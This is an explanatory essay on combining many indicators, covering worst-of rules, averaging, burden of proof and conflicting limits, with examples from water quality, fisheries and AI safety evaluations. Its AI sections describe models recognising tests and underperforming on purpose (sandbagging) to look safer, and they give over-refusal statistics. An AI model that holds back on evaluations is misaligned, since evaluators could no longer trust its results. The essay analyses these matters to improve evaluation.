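*HELM Safety*, a Stanford University project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, takes the arithmetic mean of five existing benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. One benchmark, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. Another, HarmBench, measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. A third, XSTest, also penalises a model for refusing harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. A model can therefore offset a lower score for complying with harmful requests, such as helping a scammer, by showing less social bias or answering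 more harmless questions.

The older open model Mixtral Instruct scored 0.451 on HarmBench. A model with that score and 0.95 on the other four benchmarks would average 0.85, which looks respectable. Kaiyom and colleagues also publish the individual scores and used them to identify specific weaknesses, such as GPT-4 Turbo's poor results on BBQ. Equal weighting is also questionable because the benchmarks aren't equally hard. One consists of 100 obviously unsafe prompts, so a score of 0.9 there is more alarming than 0.9 on HarmBench.

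MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, began with the worst-of rule. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, graded models on seven hazards and used each model's lowest hazard grade as its overall grade. They considered the most frequent grade and the highest one, but chose the lowest to minimise the risk of overstating a model's safety.

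This rule needs the grades to mean the same thing for every hazard, and in version 0.5 they did so only in a limited sense. To get the best grade, a model could give unsafe responses to at most 0.1% of prompts. The other four grades depended on how the model compared with a reference, which for each hazard was the worst of three leading open models. The reference gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% of prompts about sex-related crimes. A model that failed on 1.3% of the weapons prompts would therefore be graded "high risk", because its failure rate was over four times the reference's, while one that failed on 5% of the sex-crime prompts would be graded only "moderate". The grades show how a model compares with its peers on each hazard, not how much harm it could do. If all three reference models do badly on a hazard, a model that also does badly can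 still get a middling grade.

The lowest grade also doesn't show how widespread the problem is. Vidgen and colleagues rated five of 13 models "high risk" overall, though only three of them were high risk on every hazard. If the developer of one of the other two fixed all but one of that model's high-risk hazards, the overall grade wouldn't change.

MLCommons switched to a compensatory rule for version 1.0, which it named AILuminate and expanded to 12 hazards. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the overall grade is based on the percentage of unsafe responses across all hazards, divided by the same percentage for a reference system. A result between 0.5 and 1.5 is "good", and 3 or more is "poor".

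Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, and the reference system fails on 1% of the prompts for each hazard, or 120 in total. A model fails on 0.5% of the prompts for 11 hazards and 6% of those about weapons. That makes 55 + 60 = 115 failures, slightly fewer than the reference, so its overall grade is "good". On weapons, it fails six times as often as the reference and its grade is "poor". Version 0.5 used the lowest hazard grade as the overall grade, which would make this model's overall grade "poor".

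Pooling the responses also weights each hazard by its number of prompts. In version 0.5, 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate and 2,290 concerned weapons. If MLCommons had pooled those responses, hate would have made up 63% of the result and weapons 5%. This imbalance arose mainly because the designers generated so many prompts by inserting the names of different groups into templates. Pooling also counts every unsafe response equally, so a response that defames a politician counts as much as one that helps somebody build a bomb.

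AILuminate's designers wanted a single grade for non-technical users deciding, for example, whether to buy or release a system. They also publish a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer can find the "poor" for weapons. But a company that uses the overall grade to decide whether to release a model could release the one in the example without anyone checking the hazard grades.

The latest numbered version of the English benchmark appears to be 1.1. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reported its release that February, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also refers to version 1.1. In mid-2026, MLCommons' main benchmark page still gave the safety benchmark's version as 1.0, with the same grade boundaries, and listed French as available.

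Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says several frontier models earned "good" or "very good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under normal use, but every model tested became less safe when users tried to get around its safeguards. MLCommons measures resistance to such attacks in a separate draft benchmark, so a model that resists them poorly can keep a "very good" safety rating.

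## Deciding how much evidence counts as a breach

A regulator never knows exactly how much ammonia is in a river. Samples vary with the weather, the hour and the person who takes them, so she can misjudge whether a river is within its limits. It is a *false alarm* if she declares a breach when the river meets every limit, and a *missed breach* if she passes a river that exceeds at least one.

River B from the earlier example is at 90% of its limits for copper, zinc, nitrate and ammonia. Suppose measurement errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit, and any reading above the limit counts as a breach. Each pollutant then has about a 16% chance of failing because of measurement error, and the chance that at least one of the four fails is 50%. If the regulator averages the four readings, the errors partly cancel and the river fails only about 2% of the time. But with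 averaging, river A would also almost always pass, even though its ammonia is 30% over the limit.

### How false alarms add up

The regulator can allow for measurement error by requiring stronger evidence before she declares a breach. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when an indicator is exactly at its limit. With the errors above, she would then need a reading at least 16% over the limit.

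If she does this for *n* independent indicators, the chance that none of them gives a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is 18.5% with four indicators and 40% with ten. These figures are the worst case for a compliant river, because they assume that every indicator is exactly at its limit. River B would set off a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

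False alarms become a serious problem when there are many indicators. *Tales from a thousand and one ways to integrate marine ecosystem components* (Borja, Prins and colleagues, 2014) lists the 56 indicators that the European Commission chose in 2010 for judging the health of the seas. If all 56 were exactly at their limits, a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce about three false alarms on average. If the indicators were also independent, the sea would fail under the worst-of rule 94% of the time.

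To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the regulator can test each of four indicators at about 1.3%, or each of ten at about 0.5%, but these stricter tests miss more breaches. If ammonia is truly 20% over its limit, a 5% test detects it 64% of the time, compared with 41% when there are four indicators and under 30% when there are ten. Adding unrelated indicators therefore makes the ammonia limit harder to enforce.

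### Requiring proof of safety

Under the rule described so far, the river passes unless somebody proves a breach. The regulator can instead require proof that the river is safe on every indicator. With the same errors, a reading would have to be at least 16% *below* the limit to count as proof.

A river that exceeds its ammonia limit can then pass overall only if it passes the ammonia test, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other tests show. Adding indicators therefore doesn't raise the risk of missing a breach, so the regulator doesn't have to correct for their number, and they don't have to be independent. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, and Roger Berger published a general treatment of it in 1982.

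The drawback is that many safe rivers fail. A test's *power* is the chance that a truly safe indicator passes it. The table assumes independent indicators and a power of 90% for each test.

| Indicators | Chance of at least one false alarm, if a breach needs proof | Chance that a safe river passes every test, if safety needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
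| 20 | 64% | 12% |

River B would do much worse. When a pollutant is at 90% of the limit, a single reading has a 26% chance of proving it safe, and the chance of proving all four safe is below 1%. With 16 independent samples of each pollutant, the typical error falls from 10% of the limit to 2.5%, and the river passes 96% of the time.

The burden of proof also determines who benefits from poor data. In 2009, the authorities monitoring algae in Skive Fjord, Denmark, cut the number of stations from three to one. *Confidence in ecological indicators* (Carstensen and Lindegarth) reports that the uncertainty in the results almost doubled. If the regulator has to prove a breach, a cut like this protects polluters. If polluters have to prove that the fjord is safe, it gives them a reason to pay for more monitoring.

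### When errors are shared

Indicators are rarely independent, and correlation between them makes the worst-of rule less harsh. If the errors of ten indicators always moved together, the ten tests would behave like one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, compared with 40% for independent indicators. If safety must be proven, the same correlation raises the chance that a safe river passes all ten tests from 35% to about 60%.

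Shared errors within a single indicator are more dangerous because they make the regulator overconfident. Carstensen and Lindegarth's main example is eelgrass, a plant that forms underwater meadows. Divers in Lomma Bay, on the Swedish coast, placed small frames on the seabed and counted the shoots inside. The table shows the results for three six-year periods, with an illustrative minimum of 500 shoots per square metre.

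| Period | Frames | Divers | Average shoots per square metre | Confidence that the bay meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 288 | 4 | 852 | 99.98% |
| 2001–2006 | 192 | 2 | 653 | 91% |
| 2007–2012 | 96 | 1 | 694 | 89% |

The bay passes in all three periods if a breach must be proved, but only in the first if safety must be proved at 95% confidence. The last period had more eelgrass than the one before it, but confidence that the bay was safe was lower, largely because one diver placed all 96 frames. If that diver tended to choose dense patches, more frames from the same diver would not correct the error. Even for the first period, treating the 288 frames as independent would give an uncertainty of about 3%, whereas Carstensen and Lindegarth estimate it at about 17%.

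### Simulating the grades of ten lakes

Several ecologists have argued that Europe's worst-of rule grades waters more harshly than seems reasonable, including Borja and Rodriguez (2010) in *Problems associated with the 'one-out, all-out' principle, when using multiple ecosystem components*. *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) examined how measurement error affects grades under the rule.

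The study used data on ten Polish lakes, each scored separately from 0 to 1 for floating algae, attached algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish. For each score, it simulated 10,000 new samples by drawing random values around the measured one. The typical error was about 0.05, or 0.10 for invertebrates, and the study repeated the simulation with errors two and three times as large. It then graded the lakes under four rules: the worst-of rule, the same rule without invertebrates, a plain average, and an average that gave invertebrates less weight.

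Moe and colleagues counted a simulated grade as wrong if it differed from the grade that the same rule gave the original measurements. The four rules did not differ significantly in their total number of wrong grades, but the worst-of rule was more likely to make a lake look worse than it was, and the plain average was more likely to make it look better. Larger errors produced significantly more wrong grades under the two worst-of rules, but not under the two averages.

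A score's closeness to a grade boundary affected the risk of a wrong grade about as much as the size of the error did. In Lake Zarybinek, floating algae and larger plants both scored just below the boundary between "poor" and "moderate", and each received the wrong grade in more than 40% of the simulated samples.

The simulation can't show which rule is right more often, because nobody knows the true condition of the lakes. It treats the original measurements as correct, so it tests whether a grade is stable, and an average can be stable but wrong. Under the worst-of rule, all ten lakes needed restoration. Averaging exempted Lake Kiełpińskie from restoration, although two of its five groups were only "moderate".

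European guidance from 2005 recommends leaving out an indicator that is too uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but the uncertain indicator may be the most sensitive one. Moe and colleagues add that regulators are more likely to stop monitoring an indicator if they routinely exclude it from the grade.

### Several measurements of one harm

The regulator can avoid many false alarms by grouping her measurements by the harm they represent. Borja and colleagues recommend averaging when the indicators all respond to a single pressure, such as excess nutrients. If four independent readings of one harm each have an error of 10%, their average has an error of 5%, so averaging reduces false alarms and makes real breaches easier to detect. Averaging readings of four different harms also reduces the error, but the average can hide a breach in one of them.

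Suppose there are 12 independent measurements, four for each of three harms. If any one of the 12 can establish a breach at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is up to 46%. If the four measurements for each harm are pooled, and any one of the three pooled results can establish a breach at the same level, the chance is at most 14%.

A counting rule may be an easier way to reduce false alarms, but it can miss a real breach. Borja and colleagues describe a "two-out, all-out" version, under which a place fails only if at least two indicators do. With ten independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, this cuts the chance of wrongly failing a place from 40% to about 9%. But suppose ammonia is the only pollutant over its limit and the ammonia test is certain to detect it. The river still fails only if at least one of the other nine tests gives a false alarm, which happens at most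 37% of the time. Otherwise, the regulator passes the river despite good evidence of a breach.

Pooling can also mislead when measurements of the same harm differ in sensitivity. Tests on adult and young fish both measure toxicity, but the young are often more vulnerable. If the young die while the adults survive, the average result will understate the danger to the fish population.

### Three kinds of evidence about one river

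US regulators use three kinds of evidence to judge whether a river can support aquatic life. Chemists measure individual pollutants, laboratories expose small fish and invertebrates to samples of wastewater, and biologists survey what lives in the river. In 1991, the EPA adopted a policy of *independent applicability*, under which any one of the three is enough to establish a problem, even if the other two show none.

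Although all three concern the same harm, EPA argued against pooling them because each can detect damage that the others miss. Chemical analysis can reveal a threat before anything dies, but only from the chemicals that someone tests for. Toxicity tests detect harm from unknown chemicals and mixtures, but they are usually short. A survey can reveal damage from any cause, including lost habitat, but only after it has happened. A river that is healthy in a wet year may also not stay healthy in a drought.

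Some states and dischargers preferred to weigh the evidence together. They argued that a chemical limit is only a prediction from laboratory tests, and that copper is often less toxic in a river because much of it binds to organic matter. On this view, a careful survey that finds plenty of fish and insects is better evidence than the copper reading.

A survey of 431 Ohio sites, cited in EPA's 1990 guidance on biological criteria, suggests how often the dispute matters. Chemistry and biology agreed at 58% of the sites. At 36%, biologists found damage although chemical tests showed no problem, and at 6%, chemical tests showed a problem but biologists found no damage. Most disagreements therefore involved direct evidence of damage, and supporters of weighing the evidence would probably call those rivers impaired too.

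At the other 6%, a clean survey is persuasive if it covered sensitive species in the season when the pollutant was highest, and much less so otherwise. Under EPA's policy, a state couldn't simply overrule the chemical result, but it could study the site and justify a different limit there. This is slower, but the state has to explain why the original limit was wrong and apply the new one to later readings too.

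### Testing one AI capability in several ways

AI developers have a similar problem within a single *risk domain*, a class of severe harm that they assess separately. In biology, for example, Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can test this directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which uses observable indicators to estimate a risk that nobody can observe directly.

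Developers rely on three main kinds of test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In *red-teaming*, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an *uplift trial*, volunteers attempt a safe task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one, some with the model's help and some without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet using uplift trials with novices, tasks related to acquiring pathogens, and LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research skills.

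Each kind of test can miss a dangerous model or overstate the danger of a harmless one. A model may know the right answers but be unable to guide a novice through a failing experiment. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming depends on the skill and creativity of the testers, who can't try every possible input.

Of the available indicators, uplift trials most closely measure the real harm, but they are often too small to be conclusive. Suppose 25% of volunteers succeed at a task without the model and 50% succeed with it. With 20 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the improvement only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 45 people in each group. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a worrying report from the red team.

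### Ruling a capability out

A *rule-out test* requires the developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, describes one. The developer finds a task that any model with the capability should be able to do, such as a prerequisite step in laboratory work. It then tries hard to get the model to succeed, including by giving it tools and *fine-tuning* it (training it further for the task). If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the capability. If the developer can't rule the capability out, it must add the required safeguards or stop development and deployment until it has.

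Here a single reassuring result can be enough to rule out a capability, which is the opposite of the worst-of rule. This is sound for one well-chosen task, but not if the developer can pick the result it likes from many tasks. Suppose a model has the capability, and each task has an independent 5% chance of making it look incapable. A developer that runs ten tasks and accepts any one failure as proof will wrongly clear the model 40% of the time. The template guards against this by having an internal committee and an outside organisation review the evidence before deciding what the developer has ruled out.

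A model can succeed at the task without being dangerous, just as many biology students can answer questions about laboratory protocols without being able to make a weapon.

### Numerical cut-offs and overall judgement

Outsiders can check a numerical cut-off more easily than a judgement. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most developers. Magic's 2024 policy calls for a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries to be released. The answer rate measures how reliably the model refuses, but may reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

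Even a simple cut-off needs a rule about how much evidence is enough. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model answers 8 of 200 restricted queries. Its observed rate is 4%, which is below the limit, but 8 answers would not be unusual for a model whose true rate was 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model could answer at most 4 of the 200.

METR's template leaves the cut-offs blank for each developer to fill in, but requires a model to score below every one of them. Its biology examples are two benchmarks on laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on one and 38.4% on the other, compared with 57.4% and 20% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Under this worst-of rule, reaching any one cut-off triggers only more intensive tests. A false alarm at this stage uses some of the developer's time and money, so a strict rule is easier to justify than it would be for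 the final decision.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also had two stages, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Automated tests came first, and an internal safety group could then call for expert red-teaming or an outside assessment. A second stage can correct false alarms, but it can also dismiss real breaches. If the automated tests flag 90% of dangerous models and the experts confirm 90% of those, the two stages catch only 81%.

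The final decision is often an overall judgement. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" reviewed the results and decided whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to make such a judgement from conflicting evidence in a separate risk domain, AI research. Its threshold was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher. In its system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out this ability. But none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

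These results are compatible, because a model can succeed at every task in a set of rule-out tests and still lack the capability. The employees had also seen the model do real work, which is messier than a benchmark. But they all worked for a company with a stake in the answer. Their opinions may share an error, as with the frames placed by one diver, and surveying more of the same staff would not remove it. Kasirzadeh calls for ways to hold developers responsible when they rate a dangerous model as safe. A developer could also reduce wishful thinking by announcing before the tests which results would change its decision.

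### When a model recognises a test

Test results can mislead if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but the developer can no longer assume that its behaviour in the test is typical.

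If the model holds back on dangerous tasks, or refuses more carefully than usual, it can look safer than it is on every test. Neither averaging the results nor using the worst-of rule removes this shared error, because even the worst result is too good. Rule-out tests are especially vulnerable because the model passes them by failing the task.

Test scores are more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it, because a model can underperform on purpose but can't easily fake an ability it lacks, unless it saw the answers during training. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence of a capability, while a low score needs more support to show that the capability is absent. Testers can fine-tune the model to succeed at the task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back, or disguise tests as ordinary work. If the model does well on a disguised task and badly on an obvious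 exam in the same skill, the developer should give more weight to the disguised task.

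## Handling limits that pull against each other

The wastewater plant can always meet its three limits by discharging less, because all three are maximums. Some activities also have a minimum. Water utilities add chlorine to kill pathogens, and if they add too little, people fall ill. But chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water, such as the residue of rotting leaves, and forms by-products that may cause cancer.

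Suppose killing the pathogens takes a disinfectant dose of at least 2.0 milligrams per litre, while the by-product limit allows at most 1.6. If the utility can adjust only the dose, the permitted range runs from the highest minimum to the lowest maximum. Here the minimum exceeds the maximum, so no dose is legal. A compromise dose of 1.8 breaks both limits. Under the worst-of rule, the water fails at every dose, so the rule gives the utility no basis for choosing between doses.

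The utility may also be able to remove some of the organic matter before adding chlorine, so that fewer by-products form at any given dose. If this raises the maximum dose to 2.4, the utility can use any dose from 2.0 to 2.4, even though neither health limit has changed.

### Balancing two risks in drinking water

The US Safe Drinking Water Act has a provision for this conflict. EPA normally has to set the limit for a contaminant as close to its health goal as is feasible. Section 1412(b)(5) lets the agency choose a different level if the treatment needed to meet that limit would increase the risk from other contaminants or interfere with their treatment. EPA must then minimise the overall health risk by balancing the risk from the contaminant against the risk from the others.

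EPA says it took this approach in two rules it issued in January 2006. One requires extra treatment for *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine barely harms, where a utility's source water contains a lot of it. The other requires the average at each monitoring site to meet the by-product limits, so low readings in one neighbourhood no longer offset high ones in another. A 1998 by-product rule already required many treatment plants to remove organic matter.

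The statute doesn't specify how to weigh stomach infections against cancers, so EPA has to defend the weighting its rules imply. The balance also covers only the risks that someone thought to include.

### Lead in Washington's tap water

In November 2000, Washington, DC's water supplier switched its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that produces fewer of the regulated by-products. *Lead-Chloramine Connection Strengthened* (Roberts, 2006) attributes the switch to the new federal limits. Many older homes in the city had lead pipes connecting them to the water main. Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning* explains that chlorine had been helping to hold the lead inside those pipes. After the switch, more lead dissolved into the water.

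EPA requires a utility to act if more than 10% of the homes it samples have over 15 parts per billion of lead in their water. By January 2004, more than 4,000 Washington homes had tested above that level. Hundreds were above 300, and a few homes and one school were above 5,000. Until 2002, the utility had to test only 50 homes a year.

Researchers disagreed about how much this had harmed children. Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues (2007), some of whom worked for the city's health department, screened 6,834 residents between February and July 2004 and attributed high blood lead mainly to other sources, such as old paint. But newspapers had reported the contamination in January, so many families had probably stopped drinking the water before they were tested. Lead in the blood starts to fall within weeks once exposure ends.

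A 2009 study by Marc Edwards, Simoni Triantafyllidou and Dana Best covered the years when people were still drinking the water. It found that the number of babies and toddlers with elevated blood lead had more than quadrupled compared with the period before 2001, according to the environmental campaign group EWG (2009). *Association between children's blood lead levels, lead service lines, and water disinfection*, which covers 1998 to 2006, also suggests that the water was a source of lead. Children in homes with lead pipes were more likely to have high blood lead, and the association was strongest in 2003, when the supplier used chloramine alone. The association persisted after the researchers allowed for the age of the housing, which makes old paint a less convincing explanation.

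The same study found a higher risk in homes with lead pipes even when the utility met EPA's action level, which allows high readings in up to 10% of samples. Replacing only part of a lead pipe may not have helped the children in those homes.

In 2004, the supplier began adding orthophosphate, a chemical that coats the inside of the pipes, and kept the chloramine. The city could therefore meet the limits on pathogens, by-products and lead together, but it needed an additional treatment to do so. Tests of chloramine on old lead pipes before the switch might have shown this four years earlier.

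### When one fish stops the fleet

Trawlers in the Celtic Sea, south of Ireland, catch cod, haddock, whiting and many other fish in the same nets. The EU and the UK set a quota for each stock, and boats must generally land everything they catch and count it against their quotas. Once a fleet has used up its quota for one stock, it has to stop fishing wherever it can't avoid catching that stock, even if it has plenty of quota left for the others. Fisheries managers call the stock that runs out first a *choke species*.

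The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, forecasts what happens when catch limits for different stocks conflict. *Working Group on Mixed Fisheries Advice* (Anastasi, Ball and colleagues, 2025) compares several scenarios for 33 fleets. In the "min" scenario, each fleet stops fishing when it reaches its first limit. In the "max" scenario, each fleet keeps fishing until it has used its share of every stock. The table gives some of the catches forecast for 2025, in tonnes.

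| Stock | Advised catch | "Min" | Same effort as 2021–2023 | "Max" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 0 | 0 | 774 | 1,135 |
| Whiting | 0 | 0 | 5,811 | 9,507 |
| Haddock | 4,644 | 0 | 6,156 | 10,034 |
| Megrim | 21,144 | 2,154 | 18,241 | 30,062 |
| White anglerfish | 34,983 | 9,454 | 24,100 | 49,715 |
| Hake | 52,466 | 23,273 | 48,102 | 55,893 |

The "min" scenario is the worst-of rule applied to each fleet. Because ICES advised zero catch for cod and whiting, 30 of the 33 fleets would be unable to fish. The haddock catch would fall to zero and the megrim catch to about a tenth of the advised amount. Under "max", the fleets would overfish every stock in the table.

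Even a complete halt to fishing would not bring cod back above its own limit within the year. ICES considers the stock in danger when the adult fish weigh less than 4,200 tonnes in total. Anastasi and colleagues forecast 1,889 tonnes for 2026 under "min" and 782 if the fleets kept fishing as before, so fishing less would still help a good deal.

The EU and the UK have responded by setting small quotas for *by-catch*, the fish that boats catch while fishing for something else. The EU's regulation for 2026 (EUR-Lex) explains that zero quotas could close some fisheries early by forcing boats to stop while they still had quota for other species. For Celtic Sea whiting, the EU and the UK set a 2026 quota of 2,310 tonnes despite advice for zero catch. The UK government's *Change of circumstances in fishing opportunities for British fishing boats* (2025) gives the same reason.

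The environmental law group ClientEarth says EU ministers gave in to industry pressure when they set the 2020 fishing quotas, and should have let the stocks recover instead. It supported a challenge to those quotas, which reached the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2023, an adviser to the court, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, concluded that the ministers had exceeded their discretion, as Agence Europe's *CFP rules require EU Council to set catch limits at sustainable levels* reported. The judges disagreed, finding that the ministers had not "manifestly" exceeded it, according to The Fishing Daily's *ECJ rules on fishing quotas*. The industry body Europêche (2024) welcomed the ruling, arguing that fisheries policy should also consider companies, the economy and the people involved.

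The defenders have a good case for some exception, since the alternative is to close most of the fishery, but a weaker case for the quotas ministers chose. ICES advised zero catch of Celtic Sea cod for every year from 2019 to 2026, according to its *Cod (Gadus morhua) in divisions 7.e–k* (2025), and its 2026 advice extends this to 2027. The agreed quota fell from 1,610 tonnes in 2019 to 644 in 2022 and stayed there until at least 2025. By 2024, ICES estimated that the adult stock weighed only 366 tonnes. The boats caught about 272 tonnes that year, well below the quota, so the quota was probably not restraining them. Fishing pressure was still more than three times the rate ICES considers sustainable.

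Fishing may not be the only cause of the decline. The chair of ICES's advisory committee called fishing "the only factor we can control" when ICES (2025) extended its zero-catch advice to Celtic Sea haddock.

### Four ways out of a conflict

A regulator should first look for something else to change, because that may let her keep every limit. Utilities can remove organic matter or coat their pipes. Fishing fleets can use nets that let cod escape, or avoid the places and seasons where cod gather. A UK minister told Parliament that the UK and the EU had agreed new measures of this kind for the Celtic Sea for 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Such a change may also affect indicators that nobody was worried about, as chloramine did in Washington, so the regulator has to check all of them again.

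If no lever resolves the conflict, she can rank the limits and accept a breach of the less important one. The World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines advise utilities not to weaken disinfection in order to control by-products. In the example without organic-matter removal, the utility would use a dose of 2.0, enough to meet the pathogen limit, and accept that this is 25% above the by-product ceiling. It would not raise the dose to 3.0 for extra protection against pathogens, because the ranking gives priority only to meeting the pathogen limit, which a dose of 2.0 already does.

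A strict ranking can be too rigid. If zero catch of cod always came first, most of the Celtic Sea fleet would have to stop to save the last few tonnes. A bounded exception avoids this by allowing a breach of limited size and duration, on stated conditions. European water law has exemptions of this kind. The bound has to be tight enough to matter. A cod quota larger than the adult stock hardly restricts anyone, and an exception has no real end date if ministers renew it every year.

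When none of this resolves the conflict, the regulator has to accept more of one harm to reduce another. She should say so and publish how much of one harm she will accept for a given reduction in the other, so that the people who bear the harm can contest it. The alternative is to make the trade-off without disclosing it, by loosening a limit until the conflict disappears or by no longer measuring one of the harms. The local agencies at Tulare Lake came close to this when they set the shallow aquifer's threshold at the bottom of the aquifer, although they did explain why they were giving it up.

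### What a limit costs

To trade well, the regulator needs to know what each limit costs. Economists call this the limit's *shadow price*: how much more the activity could earn if she relaxed that limit slightly and left the others alone. If *V* is the most the activity can earn under limits *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the shadow price of limit *i* is the rate at which *V* rises with *b*ᵢ:

λᵢ = ∂V/∂bᵢ

Suppose the wastewater plant earns $500 a day for each unit it discharges. At 90 units, ammonia in the river reaches its limit of 0.90 milligrams per litre, and each further unit adds 0.01. Raising the limit to 0.91 would let the plant discharge one more unit and earn another $500 a day, so the ammonia limit has a shadow price of $500 a day for each 0.01 milligrams per litre. The oxygen and temperature limits don't bind at 90 units, so their shadow prices are zero. If the regulator kept raising the ammonia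 limit, its shadow price would fall to zero once discharge reached 120 units, because the oxygen limit would then bind instead.

The shadow price is an exchange rate between ammonia and money, even if the regulator never meant to set one. By refusing to relax the limit, she acts as though keeping 0.01 milligrams of ammonia out of each litre is worth at least $500 a day. If another plant on the same stretch of river could remove that much for $50 a day, the two plants could keep the river just as clean for $450 a day less.

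This doesn't show that the rate is right. If the price of the plant's product doubled, the shadow price might double too, even though ammonia would be just as harmful to fish as before. A regulator who refuses such trades on principle also would not accept that she had put a price on the fish.

The Celtic Sea forecasts show roughly how much other fish the fleets give up under the zero-catch advice. In one scenario, Anastasi and colleagues keep the "min" rule but ignore the limits on cod and whiting. The fleets then catch 532 tonnes of cod, 3,987 tonnes of whiting, and about 42,500 tonnes more of other fish than under "min". That is about 80 extra tonnes of other fish for each tonne of cod and 7.5 tonnes of whiting. A minister who allows this fishing treats the cod and whiting as worth less than the other fish, and one who forbids it treats them as worth more. Either decision sets only an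 upper or lower limit on the relative value the minister gives them. The 80 tonnes is also an average over a large change in catch, and a tonne of hake may be worth much more or less than a tonne of megrim.

The cod limit has no useful shadow price of its own here. It constrains 29 fleets, but the whiting limit also constrains 26 of them, so dropping the cod limit alone would free three fleets at most. When two limits bind together, the regulator has to calculate a shadow price for relaxing both. If the limits permit nothing, as with the chlorine dose before the utility removed organic matter, there is no legal activity to value, so she can't calculate a shadow price until she changes something.

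### AI models that refuse too much

AI developers face a similar conflict when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model may answer a request it should refuse (*harmful compliance*) or refuse a harmless one (*over-refusal*). A model that refused everything would have no harmful compliance, but nobody could use it.

Researchers can make a model refuse more often by *steering* it, which means adding a pattern associated with refusal to its internal activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single* (2026) varied the strength of this steering and found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further, so very strong steering made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

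*OPIUM* (2026) measured both kinds of error on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. It compared standard steering with its own method, also called OPIUM, which is designed to increase refusals only for harmful prompts.

| Version of the model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard steering | 14.1% | 38.4% |
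| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

Suppose a company requires a model to answer no more than 15% of the harmful prompts and at least 50% of the harmless ones. None of the three versions meets both requirements. OPIUM improves on the unmodified model on both measures, somewhat like removing organic matter from the water. But it reduces harmful answers by only a little over a quarter as much as standard steering does.

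Standard steering cut full answers to harmless prompts by about one percentage point for every point it cut from harmful compliance. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found a similar rate in a different setting. An instruction meant to stop nine models from yielding to harmful nudges in moral judgements also made them yield less to helpful nudges, by about the same amount. With only nine models, the true rate could differ somewhat from one to one. Wrongly refusing a question about a recipe is not as bad as helping somebody make a poison, so a developer can't tell from a one-to-one rate in percentage points whether the exchange is worth making.

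Comparisons between models suggest that the trade-off is partly avoidable. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two errors (*r* = −0.03). The table shows results for five of the models on one benchmark.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
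| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

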